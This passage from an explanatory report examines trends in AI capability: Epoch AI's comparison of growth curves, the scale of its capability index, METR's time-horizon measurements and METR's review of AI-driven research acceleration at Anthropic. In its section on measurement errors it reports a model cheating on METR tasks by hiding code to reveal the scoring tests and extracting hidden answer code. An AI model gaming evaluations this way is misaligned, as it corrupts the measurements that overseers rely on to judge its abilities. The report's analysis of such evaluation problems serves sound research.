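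### Epoch AI's test of eight curves

A curve can fit past scores closely and still predict later ones badly. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) compared eight curves by how well they predicted scores that weren't used to fit them. In the formulas below, y is the score, t is time in years and the other letters are constants fitted to the data.

| Curve | Formula | What happens to progress |
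|---|---|---|
| Straight line | y = a + bt | Constant rate |
| Reasoning split | Two separate lines | A different level and rate for reasoning models |
| Line with an optional break | One or two joined lines | Rate may change once |
| Line with a logarithmic term | y = a + t(b + c ln t) | Speeds up very gradually |
| Quadratic | y = a + bt + ct² | Rate rises by a fixed amount each year |
| Power law | y = a + b(t + t₀)ᵖ, with p above 1 | Speeds up, by an amount that depends on p |
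| Exponential | y = a + beᶜᵗ | Rate grows by a fixed percentage each year |
| Hyperbola | y = a + b / (t₀ − t) | Score becomes infinite at a finite date |

The test used four measures of progress: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index combining several mathematics benchmarks, and an index based on WeirdML V2, a version of the programming benchmark described above. For the ECI, the researchers first fitted each curve to the data up to June 2024 and measured the error in its predictions for the next six months. They repeated this process, adding one data point each time, and chose the curve with the smallest average error.

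They also prepared the data in four ways to check whether the result depended on which models they counted. One version used only the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Another filled in the days between records with a gradual rise, so that more frequent releases would not look like faster progress. The main conclusions held in all four versions.

On the ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index, the best predictions came from fitting separate straight lines to reasoning and non-reasoning models. The reasoning models started higher and improved roughly two to three times as fast. But several other accelerating curves predicted nearly as well on each measure, so the test supports a speed-up without showing its shape. The shape matters a great deal for long forecasts, because a hyperbola may look like two straight lines over six months but eventually rises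 to infinity at a finite date.

Treating reasoning models as a separate group relies partly on hindsight, since none had been released as of June 2024. A more realistic test is what a forecaster would have predicted at the time. Ho and colleagues extended the trend as it stood at the start of September 2024 and found that it slightly underestimated the following year's progress. This also points to acceleration, though less dramatically.

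On WeirdML V2, a single straight line predicted scores best, with no sign of acceleration. Epoch AI suggests this may be because models get only five attempts to submit working code and cannot use outside tools, and companies have not focused their recent reinforcement learning on working under such limits. Alternatively, the data may cover too short a period to show a break, since they include only about a year of models from before the reasoning era.

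The agreement among the other three measures is weaker evidence than three independent results would be. They cover many of the same models, and the mathematics index uses problems from MATH, FrontierMath and a mock competition exam, all of which also feed into the ECI. Epoch AI's main caveat is that the three measures lean heavily on mathematics and programming, which companies have targeted and where a program can often check the answers. Progress may not have sped up as much on tasks with answers that are harder to check.

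WeirdML V2 can't show whether progress sped up in skills such as legal judgement or good writing, because it is a programming test that a computer scores automatically. Finding out would require a long series of scores on those skills. If the straight-line trend in WeirdML V2 scores is real, it suggests that being easy to check is not enough for a skill to improve faster, and that models may also need practice under similar conditions.

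### Does the scale create the acceleration?

As with METR's time horizon, whether progress is speeding up can depend on how it is measured. For example, if a model family scores 50%, 80% and 95% on the same benchmark in three successive years, its yearly gain shrinks from 30 points to 15, but its error rate falls by a factor of 2.5 in the first interval and 4 in the second.

| | First year | Second year | Third year | Gains |
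|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 50% | 80% | 95% | 30, then 15 points |
| Odds of a correct answer | 1 to 1 | 4 to 1 | 19 to 1 | 4 times, then 4.75 times |
| Log-odds | 0 | 1.39 | 2.94 | 1.39, then 1.56 |

If a model's score rises from 50% to 80% and then to 95% over two equal intervals, its gain halves from 30 to 15 percentage points, but grows slightly in log-odds, from 1.39 to 1.56. Log-odds are ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the share of correct answers. Both calculations are correct, and which is more useful depends on the job. If a person checks every answer, each extra correct answer saves about the same amount of work, so percentage points are a sensible unit. If the model works unattended, its owner may care more that failures have fallen from one in two to one in five and then to one in twenty, which log-odds reflect better.

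The ECI formula works in log-odds. On a benchmark with a slope of 0.21, the model family in the example would gain 6.6 ECI points and then 7.4. Ho and colleagues also tried replacing the S-curve with a straight line that stops at 0% and 100%, which would count the same results as a slowdown. The two versions fitted the real benchmark data almost equally well, so we can't tell from the data alone which one has the right unit. The overall trend may not differ much between them, because the index combines many benchmarks and most models are in the middle range of some of them.

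A deeper objection is that general capability may have no natural unit. Nobody has an independent way to check that going from 110 to 120 on the index is as big an improvement as going from 150 to 160. The scale could be stretched in some places and squeezed in others without changing the order of the models. Epoch AI says that equal gains on the ECI should in theory be equally impressive, but it accepts that other things people care about may not rise in proportion. When the index launched, a gain of 5 points went with roughly a doubling of METR's time horizon, so steady progress on the ECI would look like rapid acceleration if measured by the time horizon in hours.

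The way benchmarks are developed strengthens the objection. Researchers replace saturated tests with tasks that can distinguish between current models. More than half of the benchmarks that Ho and colleagues list came out in April 2024 or later, and many involve mathematics, programming or long chains of steps, which reasoning models are good at. If the mix of tests shifted towards these strengths just as reasoning models arrived, the index could have sped up more than general ability did.

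Different slopes could cause a similar problem. A rise from 39% to 59% corresponds to about 10 ECI points on a benchmark with a slope of 0.08, but only about 4 on one with a slope of 0.21. The method estimates each benchmark's slope to account for this. But it assumes that scores on every benchmark follow the same S-shaped curve, so if newer benchmarks behave differently from older ones, the difference could distort the models' capability scores.

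A scale with an arbitrary unit can still reveal a change of pace. To explain away the acceleration, a critic would have to argue that each point above about 127, the record in April 2024, represents only about half as much improvement as each point below it. Choosing that adjustment just to straighten the line would also be arbitrary. Whatever a point means, a forecaster who allowed for acceleration would have predicted later ECI scores better than one who assumed a constant rate.

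The changing mix of benchmarks gives critics a specific reason for such an adjustment, and the available checks only partly address this concern. When Ho and colleagues randomly removed benchmarks and repeated the fit 100 times, the average yearly gain barely changed. This shows that no small group of tests drives the overall trend, but random removal keeps the balance between subjects roughly the same, so it does little to test whether changes in that balance affect the trend.

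They also looked for signs that companies had trained their models to do well on particular tests. Models scored only about 3 ECI points higher on benchmarks whose results a major developer had published than on the rest, a gap that chance could easily produce. This is some evidence against such training, but weaker evidence against a general shift towards mathematics and programming, because a developer could improve its models on all such tasks without aiming at any one benchmark.

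The reply therefore gives good support to the claim that scores on this kind of test began rising faster around 2024, but weaker support to the claim that AI as a whole began improving faster. A stronger test would keep the mix of subjects fixed and follow models from well before 2024 to the present. Epoch AI says few benchmarks cover a wide enough range of models for this, and that it would like to add more from outside mathematics and programming.

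## Trends in the length of tasks models can complete

METR's time horizon expresses a model's ability in hours of skilled human work, whereas a point on the ECI has no meaning outside the index. The METR series goes back to GPT-2 in 2019. It covers a narrower range of tasks than the ECI, nearly all of them in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Progress on this measure is steady if the time horizon's doubling time stays constant, and accelerates if the doubling time gets shorter.

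### How METR estimates a time horizon

METR pays skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to do each task as fast as they can. The task's length is the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts. Where METR has no reliable human time, it uses an expert's estimate. The shortest tasks, such as answering a question about a programming language's syntax, take a few seconds. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) describes a task of about eight hours, which involves speeding up a program for testing share trades by rewriting part of it to run on a graphics chip.

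Each model then attempts each task several times, and a program marks every attempt as a pass or a fail. METR (2026) gives the curve that it fits to the results:

p = σ(β × (ln h − ln t))

- p is the model's predicted chance of success.
- t is the length of the task in human time.
- h is the model's 50% time horizon.
- β is the slope, which sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer.
- σ is the same S-shaped function as in the ECI formula.

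When a task is exactly as long as the horizon, the term in brackets is zero and the predicted chance of success is 50%. Rearranging the formula gives the horizon at any other success rate p as h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β), which is h × (1/4)^(1/β) for 80%.

On the original suite of 170 tasks, METR (2026) put the 50% horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 49 minutes, or 289 minutes. Its 80% horizon was 27 minutes. Those two figures determine the slope:

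β = ln 4 / ln(289 / 27) ≈ 1.386 / 2.371 ≈ 0.585

With this slope, each doubling of a task's length divides the odds of success by 2^0.585, or about 1.5.

| Human time for the task | Predicted success |
|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 91% |
| 27 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 71% |
| 4 hours 49 minutes | 50% |
| 8 hours | 43% |
| 24 hours | 28% |

The curve is shallow, meaning that success falls slowly as tasks get longer. Opus 4.5 has a horizon of nearly five hours, but it would fail more than a quarter of one-hour tasks and sometimes succeed at a task that takes a person three working days. Extending the curve to 99% success gives a horizon of about seven seconds, but that number is meaningless. METR says it would need around 300 very different tasks in each range of lengths to measure reliability that high.

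A model with a 50% chance of completing tasks of a given length may still always succeed at some of them and always fail at others. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5, which has a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded at roughly a third of tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours and always failed at another third. The horizon is based on how long tasks take people, not how long the model works. When models succeed, they are usually several times faster than people.

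### How the start date changes the doubling time

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the measure and reported the seven-month doubling time. In January 2026, METR (2026) released a revised suite of 228 tasks and used it to make new estimates for 14 models. The table gives five of those estimates and a later one for Claude Opus 4.6.

| Model | Release | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
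|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 h 46 min |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 h 1 min | 1 h 14 min to 3 h 21 min |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 h 34 min | 1 h 57 min to 8 h |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 h 20 min | 2 h 50 min to 12 h 9 min |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 11 h 59 min | 5 to 66 hours |

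The Opus 4.6 figure includes a correction from March 2026. METR had been fitting its curves with a term that penalised steep slopes, which made every curve too shallow. A strong model passes most of the tasks, so a shallower curve reaches 50% at a longer task length. Removing the penalty cut recent models' horizons by up to 20% and had a smaller effect on older ones.

The doubling time depends heavily on where the series starts.

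| Models released since | Original suite | Revised suite |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

Opus 4.5 has a horizon of 5 hours 20 minutes. Reaching 167 hours, a month of full-time work, would take about five more doublings. That would happen in July 2028 if the horizon doubles every 196 days, in September 2027 if it doubles every 131 days, and in February 2027 if it doubles every 89 days.

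Part of the reason is that scores barely rose for eight months in 2023. On the revised suite, the March version of GPT-4 scored 3.5 minutes and the November version 3.6. A trend that starts in 2023 includes this flat period, while one that starts in 2024 begins just as growth resumes. The 89-day figure therefore probably overstates the lasting pace, and it is reported without an uncertainty interval.

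The revision made progress look faster because it lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%. METR thinks the new tasks have a slightly different mix of difficulty. Since the models were mostly the same, much of the drop in doubling time from 165 to 131 days comes from the change in tasks.

The evidence for a shorter doubling time is fairly good. The interval for the doubling time since 2023 is 107 to 161 days on the revised suite, just below the interval of 162 to 223 days for the full period on the original suite. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives a doubling time of about 129 days since 2023, based on METR's data after the March correction. In May 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months for METR's 80% horizon. Four months is therefore a more defensible estimate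 of the recent pace than three. The doubling time shortened at around the same time as the break in the ECI.

A further METR update on 20 November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added far longer tasks. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, relays a report by The Information that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of tasks models can finish is doubling about every 3.6 months.

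For the update, METR also tested models on some tasks that depend on judgement, and they did much worse. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The 3.6-month doubling time applies to work that a program can check.

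### Why long horizons are hard to measure

To estimate a horizon, METR needs both tasks that a model passes and tasks that it fails. The revised suite has only 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and none over 30 hours. METR timed people on just five of those 31 and estimated the times for the rest. Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, so few tasks could set an upper limit on its ability. METR's Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing one task could have moved an early estimate of 14.5 hours to something like 8 or 20 hours. METR now warns that any figure above 16 hours is unreliable.

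The shortage of tasks began earlier. *How to game the METR plot* points out that frontier models spent 2025 moving through horizons of one to four hours, a range in which the original suite had only 14 tasks. *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* argues that the confidence intervals for GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet overlap substantially, even though Sonnet was obviously more capable. METR replies that comparisons between models are somewhat more precise than the separate intervals suggest, because models tend to succeed and fail on the same tasks.

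METR calculates its intervals by drawing random samples from its tasks and refitting the curve to each sample. The intervals account for chance in which tasks are in the suite, but not for other decisions that affect the result. METR tried several alternatives.

| Change to the analysis | Effect on the 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| Leave out tasks that are publicly available | Opus 4.6 falls from 12 hours to about 7 |
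| Count all attempts at tasks under 15 minutes as successes | Opus 4.6 falls from 12 hours to 9 |
| Treat every task over 8 hours as an 8-hour task | Recent models fall by 10% to 15% |
| Correct for errors in the task lengths | Frontier models fall by perhaps 30%, with anything from 0% to 60% possible |

In the second result, extra successes lower the model's score, which seems absurd but follows from the shape of the fitted S-curve. A steep curve allows almost no chance of failure on very short tasks. If a model fails a few of these, the fitted curve has to be shallow, and a shallow curve reaches 50% at a longer task length. Without those failures the curve is steeper, so the 50% horizon falls while the 80% horizon nearly doubles, to more than two hours.

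Most of these changes lower the horizons of the newest models more than those of older models, so METR's standard method may exaggerate the recent speed-up. But the changes are probably too small to explain the whole speed-up. After two years, a horizon that doubles every four months is about six times as long as one that started at the same length and doubles every seven months. That is a difference of about two and a half doublings, and a 30% error in the latest estimate accounts for only about half of one doubling.

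Cheating can produce much larger errors. In June 2026, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had evaluated with the same software. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests that would decide its score. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

| Treatment of cheating | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
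|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | None given |

The first figure would mean no progress since Opus 4.6 in February, and the last would mean a gain of more than twentyfold. METR considers none of the figures a robust measurement. Discarding the attempts left no data for several of the long tasks that matter most. Counting the attempts as failures may understate the model's ability, since it might have solved some of those tasks legitimately.

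Longer tasks would help, but METR pays its testers at least $50 an hour, so timing one person on one 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000. Lee doubts that many experienced programmers would give up several weeks to do it. METR would also have to keep finding tasks that a program can score and a model can't cheat on.

### Human time as a measure of difficulty

In *The latest AI scaling graph*, cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and computer scientist Ernest Davis praise how carefully METR made its tasks but reject the vertical axis of its chart. They argue that the time a task takes depends on many things besides its difficulty. For example, counting the words in a passage takes longer if the passage is longer. Bob Dylan wrote some songs in an afternoon, while Leonard Cohen worked on "Hallelujah" on and off for about five years. They also say that someone could probably assemble two reasonable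 sets of word-counting and question-answering tasks, one taking humans 30 seconds on average and the other 20 minutes, and have GPT-4 score 50% on each.

METR partly answers the word-counting example by requiring a task to be a single piece of work that nobody could easily split up, so a thousand one-hour problems count as one-hour tasks. A longer passage wouldn't make word counting a longer task in this sense, because a team could divide the passage and count each part. Debugging a complicated system is harder to split up, because each repair can expose a problem that makes sense only to someone who knows what has already failed.

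Human time still misses a lot of what makes a task hard for a model. GPT-5 always passed a third of the tasks near its horizon and always failed another third, even though these tasks take people similar amounts of time. METR also notes that in OpenAI's SWE-Lancer benchmark of freelance programming jobs, the price of a job did not correlate with how often a model succeeded, though price should roughly reflect the hours a job takes.

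The objection weakens the estimates of individual horizons more than the estimate of the trend. If a different set of tasks made every model's horizon forty times as long, as in the GPT-4 example, the doubling time would stay the same. The choice of testers raises a similar issue. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, calls METR's sample of testers very small and biased, and METR accepts that top engineers would finish the tasks faster. Faster testers would shorten every horizon, but they would change the doubling time only if their advantage differed between short and long tasks. However, a new set of tasks can affect some models differently from others. METR's own revision lowered GPT-4's horizon and raised GPT-5's, which made the measured trend faster.

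In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, written after METR added Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May 2026, Marcus adds that 50% success is a low bar. Mythos was at the edge of what the suite could measure, but he notes that even a model that has nearly exhausted the suite at 50% has plenty of room to improve at 80% or 95%. That is a good reason not to read a 16-hour horizon as the ability to take over two days of work. It isn't evidence against acceleration, because METR finds very similar trends at 50% and 80%.

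### Horizons in other domains

*How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (METR, 2025) examined whether the trend was specific to software, using existing benchmarks in other domains, including mathematics contests, graduate science questions, computer use, video understanding and self-driving. Most of these benchmarks lacked detailed human times and results for each task, so METR used a method that can work with coarser data. The estimates are therefore rougher.

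Horizons grew exponentially in most domains, about as fast as in software, though self-driving improved more slowly. Horizons for mathematics and science questions were broadly similar to those for software, but those for operating a computer through its screen were 40 to 100 times shorter, partly because models were poor at interpreting what they saw. The gap can be larger for physical tasks. METR gives Claude Sonnet 4.5 a horizon of about two minutes for making coffee in the real world.

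If two domains improve at the same rate, the weaker one trails by a fixed amount of time. With a doubling time of four months, if the tasks models can complete are 40 to 100 times shorter in computer use than in software, computer use needs roughly two years to reach software's present level. Computer use improved quickly after METR's comparison. By the end of 2025, the best OSWorld score was about the same as people's, but those tasks typically take a person around two minutes, so the score doesn't show how models would do on computer tasks lasting several hours.

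Similar growth rates are some evidence that progress is broad, but not that gains in one ability transfer to others. Most of the benchmarks have answers that are easy to check, so the comparison provides little evidence about work that requires judgement.

The UK AI Security Institute has also measured a time horizon for cybersecurity. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026), it reported that the newest models were above the earlier trend, so growth in this domain may have sped up again after 2024. Because METR's own suite includes cybersecurity tasks, these results mostly add detail about a domain it already covers, rather than testing whether the trend extends to other domains.

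### Two arguments that growth will slow

METR compared exponential, linear and hyperbolic curves in its original analysis, and the exponential fitted the data much better than the other two. The early part of an S-curve looks much like exponential growth, but METR rejects an S-curve because it has seen no sign of a slowdown, and without one, tiny differences in the data can produce very different estimates of where growth will level off.

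In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) fitted an S-curve to METR's original data, using 15 record-setting models up to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. On their curve, growth in task length, measured in minutes per year, peaked on 6 June 2025. The curve's mean squared error was 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential.

That comparison is less impressive than it looks because Ge and colleagues chose their curve to minimise errors in minutes, while METR minimised errors in the logarithm of the horizon. In minutes, a 10% miss on GPT-5's 138-minute horizon is larger than a 100% miss on GPT-4's 5-minute horizon, so a few recent models largely determine the shape of a curve fitted this way. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the two errors are not directly comparable and say that they are questioning the certainty of exponential forecasts, not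 offering a rigorous forecast of their own.

Later models have exceeded the simple S-curve. An S-curve reaches half its maximum at its turning point, which here is around June 2025. Horizons were then about 100 minutes on the original suite, which implies a ceiling of about 200 minutes. Claude Opus 4.5, released days after the last model in the analysis, scored 289 minutes, but its interval started at 110, so that result alone couldn't rule out the ceiling. Scores can be higher on the revised suite, which raised GPT-5's score by 55%. Raising the ceiling by the same percentage would put it at about five hours, still far below a horizon of a working week.

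Ge and colleagues also propose a more interesting model, in which a language model's base ability and its reasoning training each follow an S-curve and the two multiply:

horizon = γ₁ × base × (1 + γ₂ × reasoning)

Here γ₁ and γ₂ are constants, and the reasoning term is zero for models without reasoning training. As base ability levels off, gains in reasoning can keep the total growing almost exponentially until the last component passes its turning point. The fitted turning points were November 2024 for base ability and June 2026 for reasoning. Without a new breakthrough, progress should then level off.

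The data since June 2026 are few but don't favour this prediction. An S-curve's percentage growth rate has already halved by its turning point, so the doubling time should have been getting longer well before that point. The doubling time reported in November 2026, 3.6 months, shows no such change. The model could still be right if a new technique had started a third S-curve, but allowing for that makes the model hard to refute. Unless someone can identify the next technique in advance, a series of overlapping S-curves and an exponential predict much the same thing.

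The blog post *METR Time Horizons* agrees that growth has sped up but predicts that the speedup will be temporary. When reasoning models first appeared, reinforcement learning used only a small share of training compute, so developers could increase it many times over without spending much more in total. Once reinforcement learning takes up a large share, it can grow only about as fast as total compute, and the post predicts that the doubling time will return to seven months in 2026 or 2027. Models would keep the gains from the faster period, and two years of doubling every 3.5 months would leave time horizons about ten times as long as two years at the old pace.

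A commenter on the post saw signs of this in the 80% horizons, which seemed to rise steeply as developers expanded reinforcement learning and then return to their earlier slope after o3. This evidence is weak because METR fits only two numbers per model, so the 80% horizon isn't an independent measurement. The penalty that METR removed in March 2026 had also lowered 80% horizons and raised the strongest models' 50% horizons, which could make the two series appear to diverge. The UK institute's later figure of 4.2 months for the 80% horizon suggests that the faster pace had continued.

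GPT-6 Astra provides a more recent test. Starting from Opus 4.5 in November 2025, a seven-month doubling time predicts a horizon of about 13 hours by Astra's release in September 2026, or about 30 hours if we start from the top of Opus 4.5's interval. Astra's reported horizon of a working week, about 40 hours, is higher than both. That figure comes from a second-hand report and a different set of tasks, so it can't rule out that growth had begun to slow during 2026. The post also allowed for the full slowdown to arrive as late as 2027.

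## Evidence from inside AI companies

Benchmark trends can show that AI models are improving faster, but they don't show why, and outsiders can usually test only the models that companies release. Staff at an AI company also see unreleased models, the computing that went into each one and how researchers spend their time. In 2026 Anthropic let METR examine records of this kind to assess whether Anthropic's progress had sped up and how much of any speed-up came from using AI for AI research and development (R&D). METR published its findings on 5 November as *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*.

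### How METR carried out the assessment

METR's review of Anthropic ran from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR held about fifteen interviews with Anthropic employees and examined staff surveys and data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount, AI use, algorithmic efficiency gains and code volume. METR neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models, so its findings about them rest on Anthropic's own test results.

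Anthropic withheld a few items it considered too sensitive and could redact anything non-public from the published version. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. METR kept the right to disclose that a finding depended on redacted evidence, and it warned that readers would have to rely on its judgement more than is ideal.

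Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make the work harder to check, but argued that explaining exactly what drives the speed-up would help other companies go faster. His reason is plausible, but it applies most strongly to the evidence readers need to judge the cause for themselves.

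METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. Bot Mutiny also reports that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work.

### How much faster Anthropic was improving

Anthropic keeps its own version of the ECI, called AECI, which includes its internal models. METR compared how fast scores rose before and after October 2025.

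| Basis of the estimate | Rate compared with earlier |
|---|---|
| Main analysis of AECI | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other ways of analysing AECI | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, with 1.3 or 3 unsurprising |

A rate of 1.9 means that Anthropic made nearly two years of progress, at its old pace, in one year. The interval around this estimate understates the uncertainty because it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, as Brinsa (2026) explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. Changing the assumed distribution of task difficulty moves the estimate anywhere from 1.1, which would mean almost no acceleration, to 2.9, and most of these versions fit the data about equally well.

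The overall judgement also drew on the interviews and the redacted evidence, and the team was not unanimous. The comparison period, March 2024 to October 2025, begins at about the time of the break in Epoch AI's index. A doubling after that period would therefore be a second acceleration, on top of the one that came with reasoning models.

But Anthropic's earlier pace may have been unusually slow, which METR lists among the reasons it might have overestimated the acceleration. To use invented numbers, if Anthropic's scores rose by 10 points a year before October 2025 and 19 points a year afterwards, the speed-up would be 1.9 times. If the company could normally have gained 14 points a year in the earlier period, the lasting speed-up would be only about 1.4 times. The lower figure with all developers included fits this explanation, though METR also considered that Anthropic may tune its models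 to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

Like the ECI, AECI focuses on tasks with checkable results, so METR limited its conclusion to well-specified tasks. But the conclusion could also understate progress, because METR saw signs that some growth rates had recently risen further, and AECI has sometimes grown more slowly than the models' practical effects.

### Why METR gave AI most of the credit

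Training compute was the obvious alternative explanation, since developers keep increasing it and more of it generally produces better models. But it could explain the acceleration only if it had started growing faster. If Anthropic had tripled its training compute every year both before and after October 2025, compute would have contributed about as much to progress in each period. METR saw compute figures for many areas of training and said it was confident that faster compute growth was not the cause.

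Even with training compute ruled out, the speed-up could still have come from hiring, discoveries that people made without AI, or compute for experiments. METR thought that causes other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025, when the faster pace began. It guessed that by October 2026 AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up. If the overall rate had doubled from 1 to 2, AI would have added 0.8 and everything else 0.2.

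The interviews gave some support for this. According to Brinsa, one researcher said people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, but with AI they now tried far more ideas. Another researcher thought hiring was probably the biggest cause of the speed-up. Anthropic's staff did not agree on how much AI contributed.

The 80% figure is therefore an informed guess by people who had seen unusually good evidence. Measuring the effect properly would require a similar group of researchers working without AI, which Anthropic does not have. Staff also told METR that AI mainly assists human researchers, a finding that is less precise but probably more reliable. AI could not yet make the most important contributions to training a model on its own, although researchers described early signs that this might change.

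### Anthropic's earlier statements

Anthropic had published its own estimates before the assessment, and it moved steadily closer to acknowledging that its pace had doubled. This matters because, under its safety policy, the company compares its pace with a threshold of a sustained doubling attributable to AI.

METR (2026) had already criticized Anthropic's February risk report, which argued that the company's models posed very little risk of catastrophe through automated R&D. METR agreed with the conclusion, partly because of its own tests, but considered the evidence inadequate. The report relied on a small staff survey with coarse answer options, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR also objected that AI could substantially speed up research long before automating all of it.

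The April system card (the safety document that accompanies a model) for Claude Mythos Preview described the speed-up as "well short" of a doubling and concentrated in engineering. The public version of the August risk report stated that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa compares this with the private version that METR read, which gave a central estimate of just under 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that an overall speed-up of more than 2 seemed plausible. METR calculated that one of the private indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97.

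Both versions may have been technically accurate, since 1.97 is below 2, but a reader of the public one would have little idea how close the figure was. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR as saying that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration". In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but thought the models had plausibly already crossed its early-warning threshold.

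According to the newsletter thezvi, the September system card for Claude Opus 5.5 put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more, and the card for a Haiku model, one of Anthropic's smaller models, put it at about 1.7 times. METR (2026) contributed a short evaluation to the Opus 5.5 card, based partly on ten working days of access to the model, and Anthropic could edit the text before METR approved it. The autumn assessment had far better access, so the higher estimate in November reflects better information as well as any real change in pace.

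McCandlish said on 5 November that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, but that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up research. He promised Anthropic's own analysis in the coming weeks, including where the company stood in relation to its safety policy.

Anthropic also measures how much of its R&D Claude leads. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, it put the share at 26% in August, up from under 1% in February. People still supervised this work, and Anthropic used its own models to rate how much of it Claude led. The writer Benjamin Todd, quoted by thezvi, extrapolates from the company's data that Claude will lead internal research by mid-2027 and that automation will plausibly be nearly complete by the end of that year.

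A share of the work is a poor measure of speed, because a 26% share is compatible with either a small speed-up or a large one. If the 26% referred to working time, and Claude's part then needed no human time, people would have 74% of the old work left and could finish the whole about 1.35 times as fast (1/0.74). Supervision would reduce that gain. But the measure leaves out help with work that people still lead, and METR found that most of the speed-up came from such help.

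### Why released models show a steadier trend

The best public ECI score rose by about 15 points a year from late 2024 to mid-2026, with no clear change of pace in October 2025. This appears at first to conflict with METR's estimate.

Unreleased models may explain part of the difference. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR's data included three unreleased models, Models 2, 3 and 4, which finished training between July and October 2026. METR placed each model on its timeline at the date when most Anthropic employees could use it. A constant delay between internal use and public release would shift the public trend to later dates without making it less steep. The internal trend rises faster only if the delay is growing or the company never releases some of its best models.

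thezvi argues that someone who looks only at public models could see a single jump with Mythos and no change of pace otherwise, and that the internal models make a lasting acceleration more convincing. Yet on its account, adding the latest of them raised the estimate only from about 1.7 to 1.9. Most of the measured speed-up was present without them.

The other likely explanation is that Anthropic was catching up. The public trend follows whichever company holds the record, and most of the record-setting reasoning models listed earlier came from OpenAI. A company that starts behind can double its pace while the record, held by a rival, keeps rising at the old rate. If the company then takes the lead, keeps up its pace and releases its best models, the record should rise faster too. Anthropic took the public record only in June 2026, so there has been little time to see whether this happens.

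Combined revenue figures can be similarly misleading. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, estimates that the combined revenue of leading AI companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an eightfold annual rate in early 2026. But OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold. The total accelerated because Anthropic's share of it grew, even if neither company's own growth rate changed.

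There is less evidence about research inside other companies. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (September 2026), Ramez Naam interprets OpenAI's results on real research tasks as showing little or no improvement. If he is right, that is evidence against models taking over research at OpenAI. It is weaker evidence against models speeding up research by assisting people, because a model can save researchers a lot of time without being able to finish their tasks alone.

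### Why a twelvefold gain need not mean twelvefold progress

In informal Slack polls, Anthropic employees reported that the company's most capable internal model made them about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. According to The Indian Express, that was double the gain they reported with Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. Staff voted with emoji reactions, and METR treated the result as very loose evidence. Even if the answers were exactly right, they would not mean that Anthropic's models improved 12 times as fast.

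Suppose a research project takes 100 days. Staff spend 55 of them choosing ideas, writing code and interpreting results, and the other 45 waiting for computers to run experiments. AI speeds up everything the staff do but leaves the waiting time unchanged.

| Speed-up of staff work | Staff days | Waiting days | Total days | Speed-up of project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55 | 45 | 100 | 1 |
| 4 times | 13.8 | 45 | 58.8 | 1.7 times |
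| 12 times | 4.6 | 45 | 49.6 | 2.0 times |
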